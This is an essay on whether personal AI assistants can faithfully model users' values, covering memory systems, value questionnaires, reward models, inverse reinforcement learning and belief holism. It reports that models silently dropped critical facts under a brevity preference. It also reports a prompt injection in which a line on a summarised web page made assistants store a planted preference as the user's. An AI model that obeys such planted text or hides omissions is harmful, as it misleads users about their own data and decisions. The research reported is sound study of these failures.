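# Can a personal AI assistant represent what you value?

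## What does it mean for an assistant to represent a person's values?

A personal AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model with access to other software, that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries out tasks for one person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. Meeting those expectations is difficult because an assistant needs some idea of them to draft a letter, pick a hotel or negotiate a bill, and people rarely spell them out. Developers therefore give the assistant a user model, which is whatever it stores or infers about a person and uses to make predictions about them or act for them.

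### What assistants do and what they store

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's user model can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing guidance the user writes. When the memory feature first appeared in April 2024, it mainly saved what users told it to save. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes its replacement, a background process that reviews many conversations and keeps an up-to-date synthesis of them. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July changes in August to say that the user went. OpenAI wants memory to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current. Users can read and correct a summary of the synthesis, although the summary may omit details available to ChatGPT.

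Google's Gemini can draw on more material. With permission, it can use Gmail, photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, according to Google. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size for the family minivan. Gemini found the size, suggested all-weather tyres, citing photos of road trips to Oklahoma, and read the number plate from another photo. One person's emails and photos can exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so the software has to select and condense material for each request, a process *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls "context packing". Gemini, too, now shows users what it remembers and lets them change it, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* in November 2026.

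Companies often market all this as "being known". In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) objects to that phrase. Google's demonstration of a tool for moving memories between assistants shows a "User Onboarding Memory Log" that software assembled from asides across months of chats. Gaertner argues that such a log records what a system took someone to mean more than what they said. That seems right, and it matters more as the assistant moves from finding tyre sizes to making choices.

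### A personal advocate for everyone

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out the most ambitious version of the idea, in which each person has an AI advocate that negotiates with millions of other agents in fractions of a second. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator. In practice bargaining is difficult because people have to find one another, state exact terms and enforce what they agree. The advocate would do this work for its user. It would know, for example, that the user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, and will share a car if the detour is under ten minutes. If the user had a child with asthma, a delivery truck's agent would face a higher price for driving down the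 user's street.

The scheme depends on the user model, which would have to cover preferences, circumstances, values and resources, and generalise from them to many situations the user has never discussed. Krier calls the model "never perfect" and adds that it should change as the person does. The model's errors matter little when the agent is dealing with noise on a Sunday, but their consequences are less clear when it settles something important faster than anyone can review it.

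Suppose Amina's ageing father can no longer manage alone, and she asks her assistant to arrange care for him. It could find a care home, hire someone to come in during the day, or plan for him to move in with her. Amina feels a duty to look after him herself. Her faith teaches her to honour her parents, but not which of these arrangements would do so. Care is expensive, though her sister could look after him on some days. If he moved in, Amina would probably have to work less at a job she likes. The assistant can draw on her email, her calendar and a few years of chats.

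### Preferences, values, beliefs and utility functions

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in a given situation. For example, Amina prefers a daytime carer to a care home at current fees. A value is something she treats as a reason for choosing, such as duty or her work. A belief is something she takes to be true, for instance that her sister will come on the days she promised.

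Different values and beliefs can produce the same preference. Amina might prefer the carer because she thinks a daughter should keep her father at home, or because she believes the local care homes are bad. As long as nothing changes, nobody can tell from her choices which explanation is right. But if a good home opens nearby, only the second explanation gives her a reason to reconsider.

Economists and computer scientists often compress preferences into a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number. Preferred options get higher numbers, and options the person is indifferent between get equal numbers. For a finite set of options, such a rule exists if and only if the person's rankings are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*,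 then *a* is at least as good as *c*. Suppose Amina ranks the carer first, moving in second and the home third. A utility function could give these options 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. The numbers don't record her reasons, so the function could match every choice she makes about her father without showing whether she makes them from love, faith or fear of what her sister would think.

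### Five things "faithful" can mean

Someone who asks whether the assistant represents Amina faithfully could therefore be asking about several different achievements.

| Sense | The assistant succeeds if | For Amina |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | it gives the answers the person would give | it can fill in a questionnaire about care homes as she would |
| Action | it does what the person would do | it hires the carer she would have hired |
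| Reasons | it gives the considerations that move the person | it explains to her sister why Amina is against a home |
| Change | its model moves when the person does | it stops planning around her job once she has resigned |
| Endorsement | the person accepts how it represents and acts for them | she reads what it wrote in her name and stands by it |

An assistant can recall a preference and still fail to act on it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested recall and action separately. They placed 1,000 preferences in simulated chat histories for 50 invented people and tested 16 systems twice on each preference. One test asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other set a task where the allergy should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The best system acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it had correctly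 recalled, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, acted on about 16%. Systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy. Newer models have since overtaken these ones and the people were invented, so the percentages may not hold for current assistants and real users. The direct questions were also an easy form of prediction, because the chats already contained the answers. Still, an assistant makes the same kind of mistake if it can state Amina's working hours but arranges the carer's interview in the middle of them.

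An assistant can know the right setting and still fail to follow it within the same reply. In one case from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember the way people like to work with them, an assistant selected the option to hide its explanation and then gave three reasons. In the same benchmark, a file of notes helped the assistant keep up when a user's preference changed over time, but did not help it tell two contexts apart. One user asked, in a personal session, to take one task at a time, and the assistant applied preferences of this sort in the other context too.

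An assistant's mistakes about a person's reasons are easier to miss, because it can still be right about nearly everything else. In Woodward's example, Gemini may see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and assume that the person loves golf, when they are really there because they love their son. Gemini would correctly predict golf every Saturday until the son took up swimming instead. Woodward's remedy is for the user to type "I don't like golf", which corrects the assumption about taste but doesn't tell Gemini that the son was the reason. Amina's motives are similarly unclear from her history. She might have spent three evenings searching for care homes because she wants one, or because she is looking for reasons to refuse the one her sister found.

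*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares how models use a stored preference when the evidence for it is settled, when it is uncertain, and when later evidence has revised it. Models mainly acted on the preference in 83% of responses in the settled cases, where that is appropriate, but also in 59% of the uncertain ones and 52% of the revised ones. Asking the user rose only from 7% to 21%. Venkatachary admits that Gemini might make a painful mistake of this kind by suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Updates also call for different responses, and *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) separates correcting a fact from adopting a new goal. If Amina explains that it was her uncle who fell in March, the assistant should review everything it inferred from the fall. If she says that keeping her job now comes first, her earlier statements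 were still true when she made them, and only the grounds for the present decision have changed.

Personalising a model does not by itself ensure that the user would endorse its outputs. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment as adapting a language model's outputs to an individual user. An ordinary model assigns a probability to each next word given the words so far, *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎); a personalised one also conditions on the user, *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎, *U*ᵢ). The formula does not require outputs that the user would reflectively endorse as being in their best interest, and Kirk and colleagues expressly do not claim that personalisation produces them.

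*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that a stored preference for short answers leads models to drop information that is critical to the user's decision. When the user had stated the preference, the models gave no notice of between 78% and 96% of the omissions. In a sense these models did as the user asked. But if Amina once asked for short answers, she did not agree to a summary of a care contract that omits the notice period. Models can also save a preference the user never stated. After summarising a web page with one visible line addressed to AI assistants, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the planted preference as the user's own in every episode.

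A person's endorsement isn't quite enough to show that an assistant represents their values, because people also endorse flattering errors about themselves. Amina might happily approve a profile in which she puts her father first whatever the cost, then choose otherwise when she sees the fees.

### Delegates and trustees

When the profile and the choice diverge like this, what the assistant should do depends on whether it is a delegate, who acts on the person's expressed wishes, or a trustee, who acts on its own judgement of the person's interests. The distinction comes from the theory of political representation. Edmund Burke, the classic trustee, told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

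Suppose Amina asks her assistant late one evening to find her father a place in a care home by Friday. An assistant acting as a delegate would start ringing homes. One acting as a trustee, with months of messages in which she swears she will never put him in a home, might wait until morning or look for a carer instead. The delegate still needs a good model of her, since her instruction does not mention price, distance or a prayer room. The trustee also needs a view of what is good for her and the authority to act on it, which she may never have given.

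Krier calls the advocate "a fiduciary extension of yourself", which suggests both a trustee and a delegate. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or the manager of a trust, owes a client independent judgement as well as loyalty, whereas an extension of oneself would presumably have no judgement of its own. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a discount if the user lets the advocate discourage purchases of sugary food. A user who accepts has told a delegate to act as a trustee when they shop. The advocate then resists what the user wants at that moment because of what the same user wanted earlier, so even a strict delegate has to determine which of two expressed wishes counts.

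### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Any user model simplifies. Onora O'Neill's *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987) distinguishes abstraction, which leaves out true things, from idealisation, which asserts something false. A model of Amina that records her budget and working hours but not her faith is an abstraction. Everything in it is true, and it is adequate for comparing bus routes to the clinic. A model on which her duties to her father and to her employer never conflict is an idealisation, and it is false whatever the assistant uses it for.

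An abstraction that omits too much needs more information, but an idealisation also needs someone to withdraw its false assumption, since more data interpreted under that assumption may only reinforce it. In software, the distinction between the two can be unclear. If a program treats every missing entry as a zero, leaving out Amina's faith amounts to claiming that it gives her no reasons.

Two kinds of idealisation are easily confused. A modelling idealisation is a simplifying assumption that modellers know is false, such as that a person's preferences are perfectly consistent. They make it because it simplifies the mathematics or because a utility function would not exist without it, and they would drop it if they could. A normative idealisation replaces what a person values with what they would value if they were better informed or more reflective. Its defenders consider this an improvement.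 Whether an assistant should ever act on it is an ethical dispute that greater accuracy would not settle.

The danger is in treating a simplified model of a person's preferences as what she really wants. Suppose Amina favours hiring the carer on Monday, using the spare room on Wednesday, and hiring the carer again on Friday. Software that assumes consistent preferences will treat Wednesday's preference as noise and report a steady preference for the carer. That may be a sensible way to model her preferences. But if the assistant then hires the carer on the grounds that this is what Amina really wants, it overrules part of what she thinks without any argument that it should.

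## How does an assistant build its model of a user?

An assistant can learn about its user from notes it has kept, a questionnaire, a conversation, the user's choices between pairs of options, or a record of what the user does. The big commercial assistants mostly use notes and past chats, and the other methods come largely from research. To infer what a person values from any of this evidence, each method needs a simplifying assumption about how the two are connected.

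### Stored memories and retrieval

ChatGPT can reuse a remark that the user never asked it to save. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once said they like Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when they ask what to have for lunch. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it.

A common way to select notes for a request is to convert each note into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the new request in the same way, finds the notes closest to it and adds them to the prompt. If Amina asks for someone who can come on weekday mornings, the software can easily match a note about her working hours but not a remark about prayer, though the remark may matter more to whom she would let into the house.

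The retrieval systems tested in *Why Bother Me Again?* sometimes stored how a user liked to work but failed to find it when making a decision. They chose no better than a model with no memory.

Assistants also use memories where they shouldn't. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this over-personalisation, where personal details make an answer distracting, flattering or intrusive. Its remedy is to show users several versions of an answer that use memory differently, and train a reward model on their judgements of whether and how the memory should have shaped the answer. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for the same decision.

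An assistant that stores memories treats a remark made on one occasion as a standing preference that applies whenever a similar subject comes up. This is harmless when the remark is about Thai food. But if Amina once wrote, after a bad week, that living with her father would be a nightmare, the note will match every later request about his care.

### Value questionnaires

A questionnaire is meant to measure what stays the same about a person from one occasion to the next. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known theory of these stable values. Its refined version lists 19, including tradition, achievement and caring for people close to you, and arranges them in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used Schwartz's questionnaire to adapt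 a language model's advice to individuals.

The questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. Averaging the answers for each value and then subtracting the respondent's overall average gives a score *u*, which is positive for values that matter more to this respondent than most. When a request arrives, a language model labels how relevant each value is to it, with *r* equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two numbers and steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products. Here is how that might go when Amina asks what to do about her father, with invented scores:

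| Value | Her score *u* | Relevance *r* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for those close to her | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Tradition | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Achievement | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Personal security | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The prompt would name caring and tradition as the values to follow, and personal security as one to play down. Achievement, which covers Amina's job, would be left out by a small margin. If the labelling model had detected nothing religious in a message about fees and given tradition a 0, achievement would have taken tradition's place, and she would have received rather different advice.

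Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict, using 152 real profiles chosen from a survey of 959 Americans to be as different from each other as possible. Another language model rated the values in each answer, and the researchers measured how well the order of those values matched the user's own, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.13 without personalisation, and the same when told the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Giving it the complete value profile raised the score to 0.29, and giving it only the selected values raised it to 0.37. Adding small trained modules, one for each value, raised it to 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern with prompts alone, so choosing the relevant values seems to help more than supplying all of them.

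The improvement was much less obvious to human readers. When 51 people rated answers with and without the selected values, their ratings of the targeted values were only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale with those values included. Their ratings correlated moderately with the automatic rater's scores, at 0.48. The model's reasoning also got somewhat worse as personalisation grew stronger, though people penalised this less than the automatic judge did. Users who put power, status or achievement first got the poorest matches, perhaps because those priorities conflict with the model's cautious and helpful defaults.

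In the last section's terms, Poole and Jahanbakhsh aim at a person's reasons more than at prediction or action, and they say that they are not trying to predict what users would choose. Their method treats values as stable across situations and uses one labelling model to decide for everyone which values a request raises. They acknowledge that the same situation may raise different values for different people. In Amina's case, whether a question about care fees is also a religious question depends on her. When it combines the trained modules, the method also assumes that the effects of values add up, although values can interact and some may not be comparable.

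A user can also give an instruction instead of filling in a questionnaire. *VISA* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a user ask for a more "conservation-oriented" answer, which in Schwartz's theory means one more concerned with tradition, conformity and security. One model scores the values in the original answer, another translates the instruction into changes to those scores, and a third rewrites the answer to match. The paper's tests also show that rewriting an answer to express different values can lose some of its content. With detailed prompts, Gemini 3 Pro's score for preserving the original content fell to 0.49, compared with 0.87 for the purpose-built rewriter. An assistant that makes its advice about a care contract sound more traditional could likewise lose some of the contract's details.

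### Elicitation by conversation

People can use the same word for a value and mean different things by it. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that asks each user what they mean. In one study, 21 people watched a simulated farmer pick apples on a small grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, and taught the system what they considered respectful behavior by the farmer.

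The software groups more than a thousand recorded runs by similarity and shows the user one from each group. The user explains in a sentence or so whether the farmer was respectful. A language model then guesses which feature the user cares about, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggests others, such as picking up litter or leaving the neighbours' apples alone. The user can revise their definition and judge the runs again. Finally, the user judges the runs that the software predicts with the least confidence, and the software builds a personal reward model from everything the user has said.

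Definitions of respect varied widely, as did nine people's views on ethical driving in a second study, and the system captured them more accurately than the baselines did. The method assumes that the user already has a definition for the conversation to uncover. Blair and colleagues doubt that this is always so, and they designed the suggestions to make people reflect. If a user had never thought about litter until the software mentioned it, the software has helped to form the value that it then records. That might be good for the user, but it makes the reward model harder to check, because there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

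The same problem limits a more optimistic result from *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay that reports a simulation of customers looking for contractors. A language model reading free text matched customers better than standard forms did, which makes sense for wishes that don't fit a drop-down menu. Follow-up questions unexpectedly added little. But each simulated customer's wants were a fixed list of six numbers, so questions could only recover those numbers. They could not help a customer work out what they wanted, as a question might for Amina, who may not know what she thinks about care homes until somebody asks.

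### Reward models fitted to comparisons

Many people find it easier to say which of two answers they like better than to describe what they want. Developers train language models on large numbers of such comparisons, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fit a reward model, which gives each option *A* a score *r*(*A*), usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

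If two options have equal scores, the formula predicts that a person will choose each of them half the time. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's share to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The idealisation is that each option has a single score and that any choice of a lower-scored option is random noise.

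People's choices often depend on information missing from the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It includes differences between the people whose choices train a model. It can also arise within one person, for example when their preferences depend on the day of the week and the data don't record the day.

Suppose Amina's preferences about her father's care depend on her work. In 60% of weeks, her work is ordinary, and she ranks her father moving in (*A*) first, a daytime carer (*B*) second and a care home (*C*) third. In the other 40%, she has deadlines and ranks *B* first, *C* second and *A* third. The assistant sees many of her comparisons between random pairs of options, but not which kind of week each came from.

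| Option | Wins against the others | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, father moves in | 60% against *B*, 60% against *C* | 0.6 | 0 |
| *B*, daytime carer | 40% against *A*, 100% against *C* | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| *C*, care home | 40% against *A*, 0% against *B* | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The fitted model puts the carer first, although moving in is her usual favourite and she chooses it over each alternative more often than not. The model's scores imply she would choose the carer over moving in 58% of the time, but she does so only 40% of the time. No set of scores can match her choices on all three pairs, and the carer's score is raised because she always chooses the carer over the home.

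Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average win rate. This amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival a voter ranks below them. Here the voters are Amina's weeks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the old complaint that the Borda count can pass over a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

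The carer may be an acceptable answer. Amina never ranks it last, and someone who had to pick one arrangement for the whole year might reasonably choose it. But nobody decided to use this rule, and the model no longer includes the fact that Amina's answer depends on her deadlines, which is what she would most want her assistant to know.

More comparisons would not necessarily help. Moving in might be only slightly better than hiring a carer in ordinary weeks but make Amina lose her job in busy ones. Or living with her father might mean a great deal to her in ordinary weeks and be a minor nuisance in busy ones. Her comparisons would be the same in both cases, because they record which option she prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no algorithm can always work out from comparisons alone which option is best on average. They also found that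 if the missing factors add the same kind of random variation to every option, the usual method generally ranks the options by their average value.

Their partial fix is to learn a spread of scores for each option instead of a single number. On a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the spreads widened, which showed that the data was missing something, even though no one had told the model what it was. For Amina, a wide spread for moving in would be a sign that her view depends on something the assistant hasn't recorded, but the assistant would still have to find out that it was her deadlines.

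### Inference from behaviour

An assistant could also watch what a person does, without asking anything. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use behaviour to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Most of these methods assume that people usually take the action that best serves their goals and make only random mistakes.

Much human error is systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. The paper's model therefore includes false beliefs and temptation. In it, a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full worth, where *k* measures impatience, so a small reward nearby can outweigh a larger one further away.

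In one of their examples, a simulated person goes to a doughnut shop on two trips and a vegetarian café on one. The standard method infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because one of the routes makes most sense for someone who set out for the café and gave in to the doughnuts on the way. In a related experiment, 120 people also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of such a route. But 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, and the model could reach it only because its designers had programmed it to consider temptation.

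Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an assistant cannot learn both what a person wants and what their weaknesses are from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions, including mistaken ones. The person's behaviour is then *p*(*R*). The proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

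If Amina visits her father every evening, she may want his company and be good at getting it. She may also want nothing, and have a planner that produces these visits whatever she wants. Her only goal may be to do exactly what she does, and she may pursue it perfectly. Or she might want to avoid her father and reliably choose the worst means of doing so. All of these explanations predict the same visits, so watching her for longer would not separate them. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

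Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, surprisingly doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair of planner and reward. Once a program can reproduce Amina's behaviour, a few more lines turn it into the explanation that she wants nothing, or that her only goal is to behave as she does. Both are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra characters, so the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as simple as the sensible one.

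Both results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it must include many detailed judgements about which of a person's habits are mistakes. They call this a conjecture, and their case for it is weaker. The brain is complicated, so the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour might include the sensible explanation even if that explanation is long. But the reversed-reward problem remains even if the conjecture is false.

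People manage to work out what others want, so they must be relying on something more than behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra premises normative assumptions, and the natural reply to their theorem is that a few reasonable ones rule out most of the absurd explanations. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues looked at which assumptions would be enough. It isn't enough to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, since someone could consistently aim at the opposite of what they want. Shah and colleagues therefore added either the assumption that people are close to optimal or some tasks where the person's goals are already known.

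In tests on simulated agents, learning how the agents planned could beat assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that did the learning introduced errors that outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that assistants will need some built-in knowledge of human error for the foreseeable future. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An assistant that knows people underestimate how long things take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time, while one that attributes everything to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

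Later work has defined the limits more precisely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard models of behaviour, and how far a real person can depart from a model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. It proves that an observer can recover such a person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person improves, but not under others. Amina has never arranged care before, so her first few choices may reflect her inexperience more than her values.

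An assistant might also use evidence other than behaviour. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a follow-up to the theorem, describes a short program that reads another program's code and looks for a part that scores outcomes and a part that acts on the scores. If it finds both, it can report the reward function directly. It would not find such clearly separated parts in a human brain, and a version for people would need many more assumptions about how people work.

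The assistant can ask Amina what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour that it has to interpret. Believing her means assuming that she knows what she wants and is being honest. That is usually sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so an assistant that always believed her would be idealising her too.

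### Do models generalise the value or the surface preference?

Chatbots rarely run any of these inference algorithms on their users. They read some examples of a person's choices and guess what the person would choose next, and any assumptions they make are implicit in their training. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what such guesses rely on. In its example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and those doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that the patient wants explanations or that the patient wants family doctors.

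The benchmark deliberately creates this ambiguity, then tests how a model resolves it. A model might read that a user repeatedly chose a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. It then has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding, informal tool or a fair, formal one. Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Going from a handful of examples to 40 made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Tradition was an exception, with predictions following it 51% of the time.

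The other 70% were not necessarily mistakes, since the value and the style fitted the earlier choices equally well, and plenty of people do care how a tool writes. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always reasonable and that such a perfect overlap is a worst case. However, when they told the models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Models did well when the researchers named the values behind the options, which suggests that they struggle to work out the value from the examples. Newer models may do better, but, as with Amina's reasons for preferring a carer, a good record of predicting someone's choices would not show that they do.

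### What models do when the user states no values

An assistant has to make some choices without any relevant information about the user. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 Americans and to six language models, which completed each task 100 times. The tasks included choosing a flight, dividing money between places of worship, and deciding which emails to answer first. There was no mention of values in the instructions, but the tasks were hard to complete without relying on some.

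On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the human participants. Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. When working out a restaurant bill with a tip, GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, while Gemini and the human participants averaged nearly 20%. When dividing pupils into study groups, people and GPT-4o often spread the strongest pupils across the groups, while the other five models grouped pupils by ability. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks, so a user who switches assistants may get choices that reflect different values without noticing.

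Arunasalam and colleagues collected most of these data in 2024, and current models may well choose differently. Even if they matched the average American more closely, that would not solve the problem for an individual. If three-quarters of people prefer the farmers' market, a model that always chose it would still be wrong about the remaining quarter. If Amina asks for a carer and says nothing about price, her assistant has to weigh cost against quality, and it will probably do so according to tendencies it acquired in training. She may then assume the shortlist reflects her own priorities.

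## Why can a list of beliefs misrepresent the person who holds them?

The simplest way for an assistant to know more about its user, and so guess less, is to keep a longer list of the user's beliefs. Suppose Amina's assistant saves her beliefs one at a time, and one entry is "hospitals cannot be trusted". Even though she wrote those words and meant them, the assistant could badly misunderstand her, because what she meant depends on other things she thinks.

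Belief holism is the view that what a belief is, or what supports it, depends on many of the person's other beliefs. Philosophers have defended several versions, and they cause different problems for a list. (Holism of reasons is a separate idea, about whether a consideration that favours an act in one situation must favour it in others.)

### Evidence, meaning and relevance

W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) attacks the assumption that each statement has its own set of experiences that would count for or against it. Quine thought that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". A prediction rests on many beliefs, so when it fails, a person learns that at least one of them is false, but not which. They can keep any belief if they change enough of the others, and no belief is safe from revision, even a law of logic.

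If Amina's father breaks his hip and the hospital looks after him well, she might stop distrusting hospitals. Or she might decide that this hospital is an exception, that the nurses were careful because she visited every day, or that things have improved since her mother was a patient. The assistant could have an accurate list of her beliefs from the week before and still be unable to predict which conclusion she will reach.

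Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) makes the stronger claim that nobody could have compiled the list one belief at a time. Davidson asks what it would take to define a man's belief in life on Mars purely in terms of behaviour. If the man says yes when asked, his answer shows that belief only if he understands English, heard a question and meant to answer it, and each of these conditions involves another state of mind. Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem, because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires.

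An interpreter therefore has to attribute many attitudes together and find the person mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson does not regard this as generosity, because someone can be mistaken about hospitals only if they know roughly what hospitals are. If they thought that hospitals sold bread and floated on the sea, it would be hard to say that their beliefs were about hospitals. Davidson concludes that the content of an attitude "derives from its place in the pattern". He later included values in the pattern. In the introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell explains that, in his view, an interpreter has to work out what a person means, believes and wants all at once.

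Jerry Fodor's version concerns how people think. His *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) starts from mental processes that can't use most of what a person knows. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are sure the friend would never hurt you. Two equal lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor calls such processes encapsulated. Reasoning and problem-solving, by contrast, combine information from seemingly unrelated subjects. When choosing a carer, Amina might use a verse of scripture, a bus timetable and her cousin's remark about what agencies pay their staff.

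Fodor thought nobody understood how minds do this, and he doubted that computers could do it. *Holism Without Tears*, a response to him, quotes his remark that if anyone asked why a digital computer should be capable of it, "the answering silence would be deafening". Language models now combine information from very different subjects all the time, so computers can do it. Whether they can pick out the beliefs that matter to a particular person is a harder question.

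### Which kind threatens a stored list?

Davidson's version threatens a list most directly, because it applies to the entries themselves. Even if Amina never changes her mind and the assistant always finds the right entry, the words "hospitals cannot be trusted" do not settle what she believes. Here are two people she might be:

| | She remembers her mother's neglect on a ward | She has a religious view of dying |
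|---|---|---|
| What she means by the entry | Busy staff ignore old people | Doctors will keep a dying man on machines, away from his family and his prayers |
| Her father breaks his hip | She hesitates, and stays with him if he goes in | She calls an ambulance |
| The hospital gets an excellent inspection report | She feels better about it | It makes little difference |
| Her father is dying and a good ward has a bed | She might well accept | She wants him at home |

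The Amina in the last column fears that the hospital will be very good at something she doesn't want, not that it is incompetent. An assistant that had only the entry might send her inspection reports, which would be useful only to the Amina who doubts the hospital's competence. It might also avoid hospitals when her father needed one urgently, which neither Amina would want. She might also hold both beliefs, and then the assistant would need to know which matters more on a given day.

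It may also be unclear which hospitals Amina means by "hospitals". Davidson came to think that what a person's words are about depends partly on the things in a shared world that prompt them to speak, an idea he called triangulation. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (Sumpter, 2026) recommends triangulation to statisticians as a check on their models, alongside internal consistency. If everything Amina says about hospitals goes back to the one where her mother stayed, her sister probably knows this, but the assistant has only the sentence and may apply it to every hospital in the country.

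Davidson objects to assigning beliefs one by one, so a list that included the beliefs around each entry would give an interpreter much of what they need. But a similarity search for notes about hospitals would find Amina's entry and could easily miss a message to her sister that says "I still think about Mum lying there calling for someone", because it doesn't mention a hospital. The assistant would then have the entry without some of the context that gives it its meaning. If, as in Fodor's version, any belief may be relevant to any decision, a note's subject is also a poor guide to when it will matter.

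Quine's version is a threat mainly to updating. It leaves today's entries alone but makes it hard to work out what tomorrow's should be.

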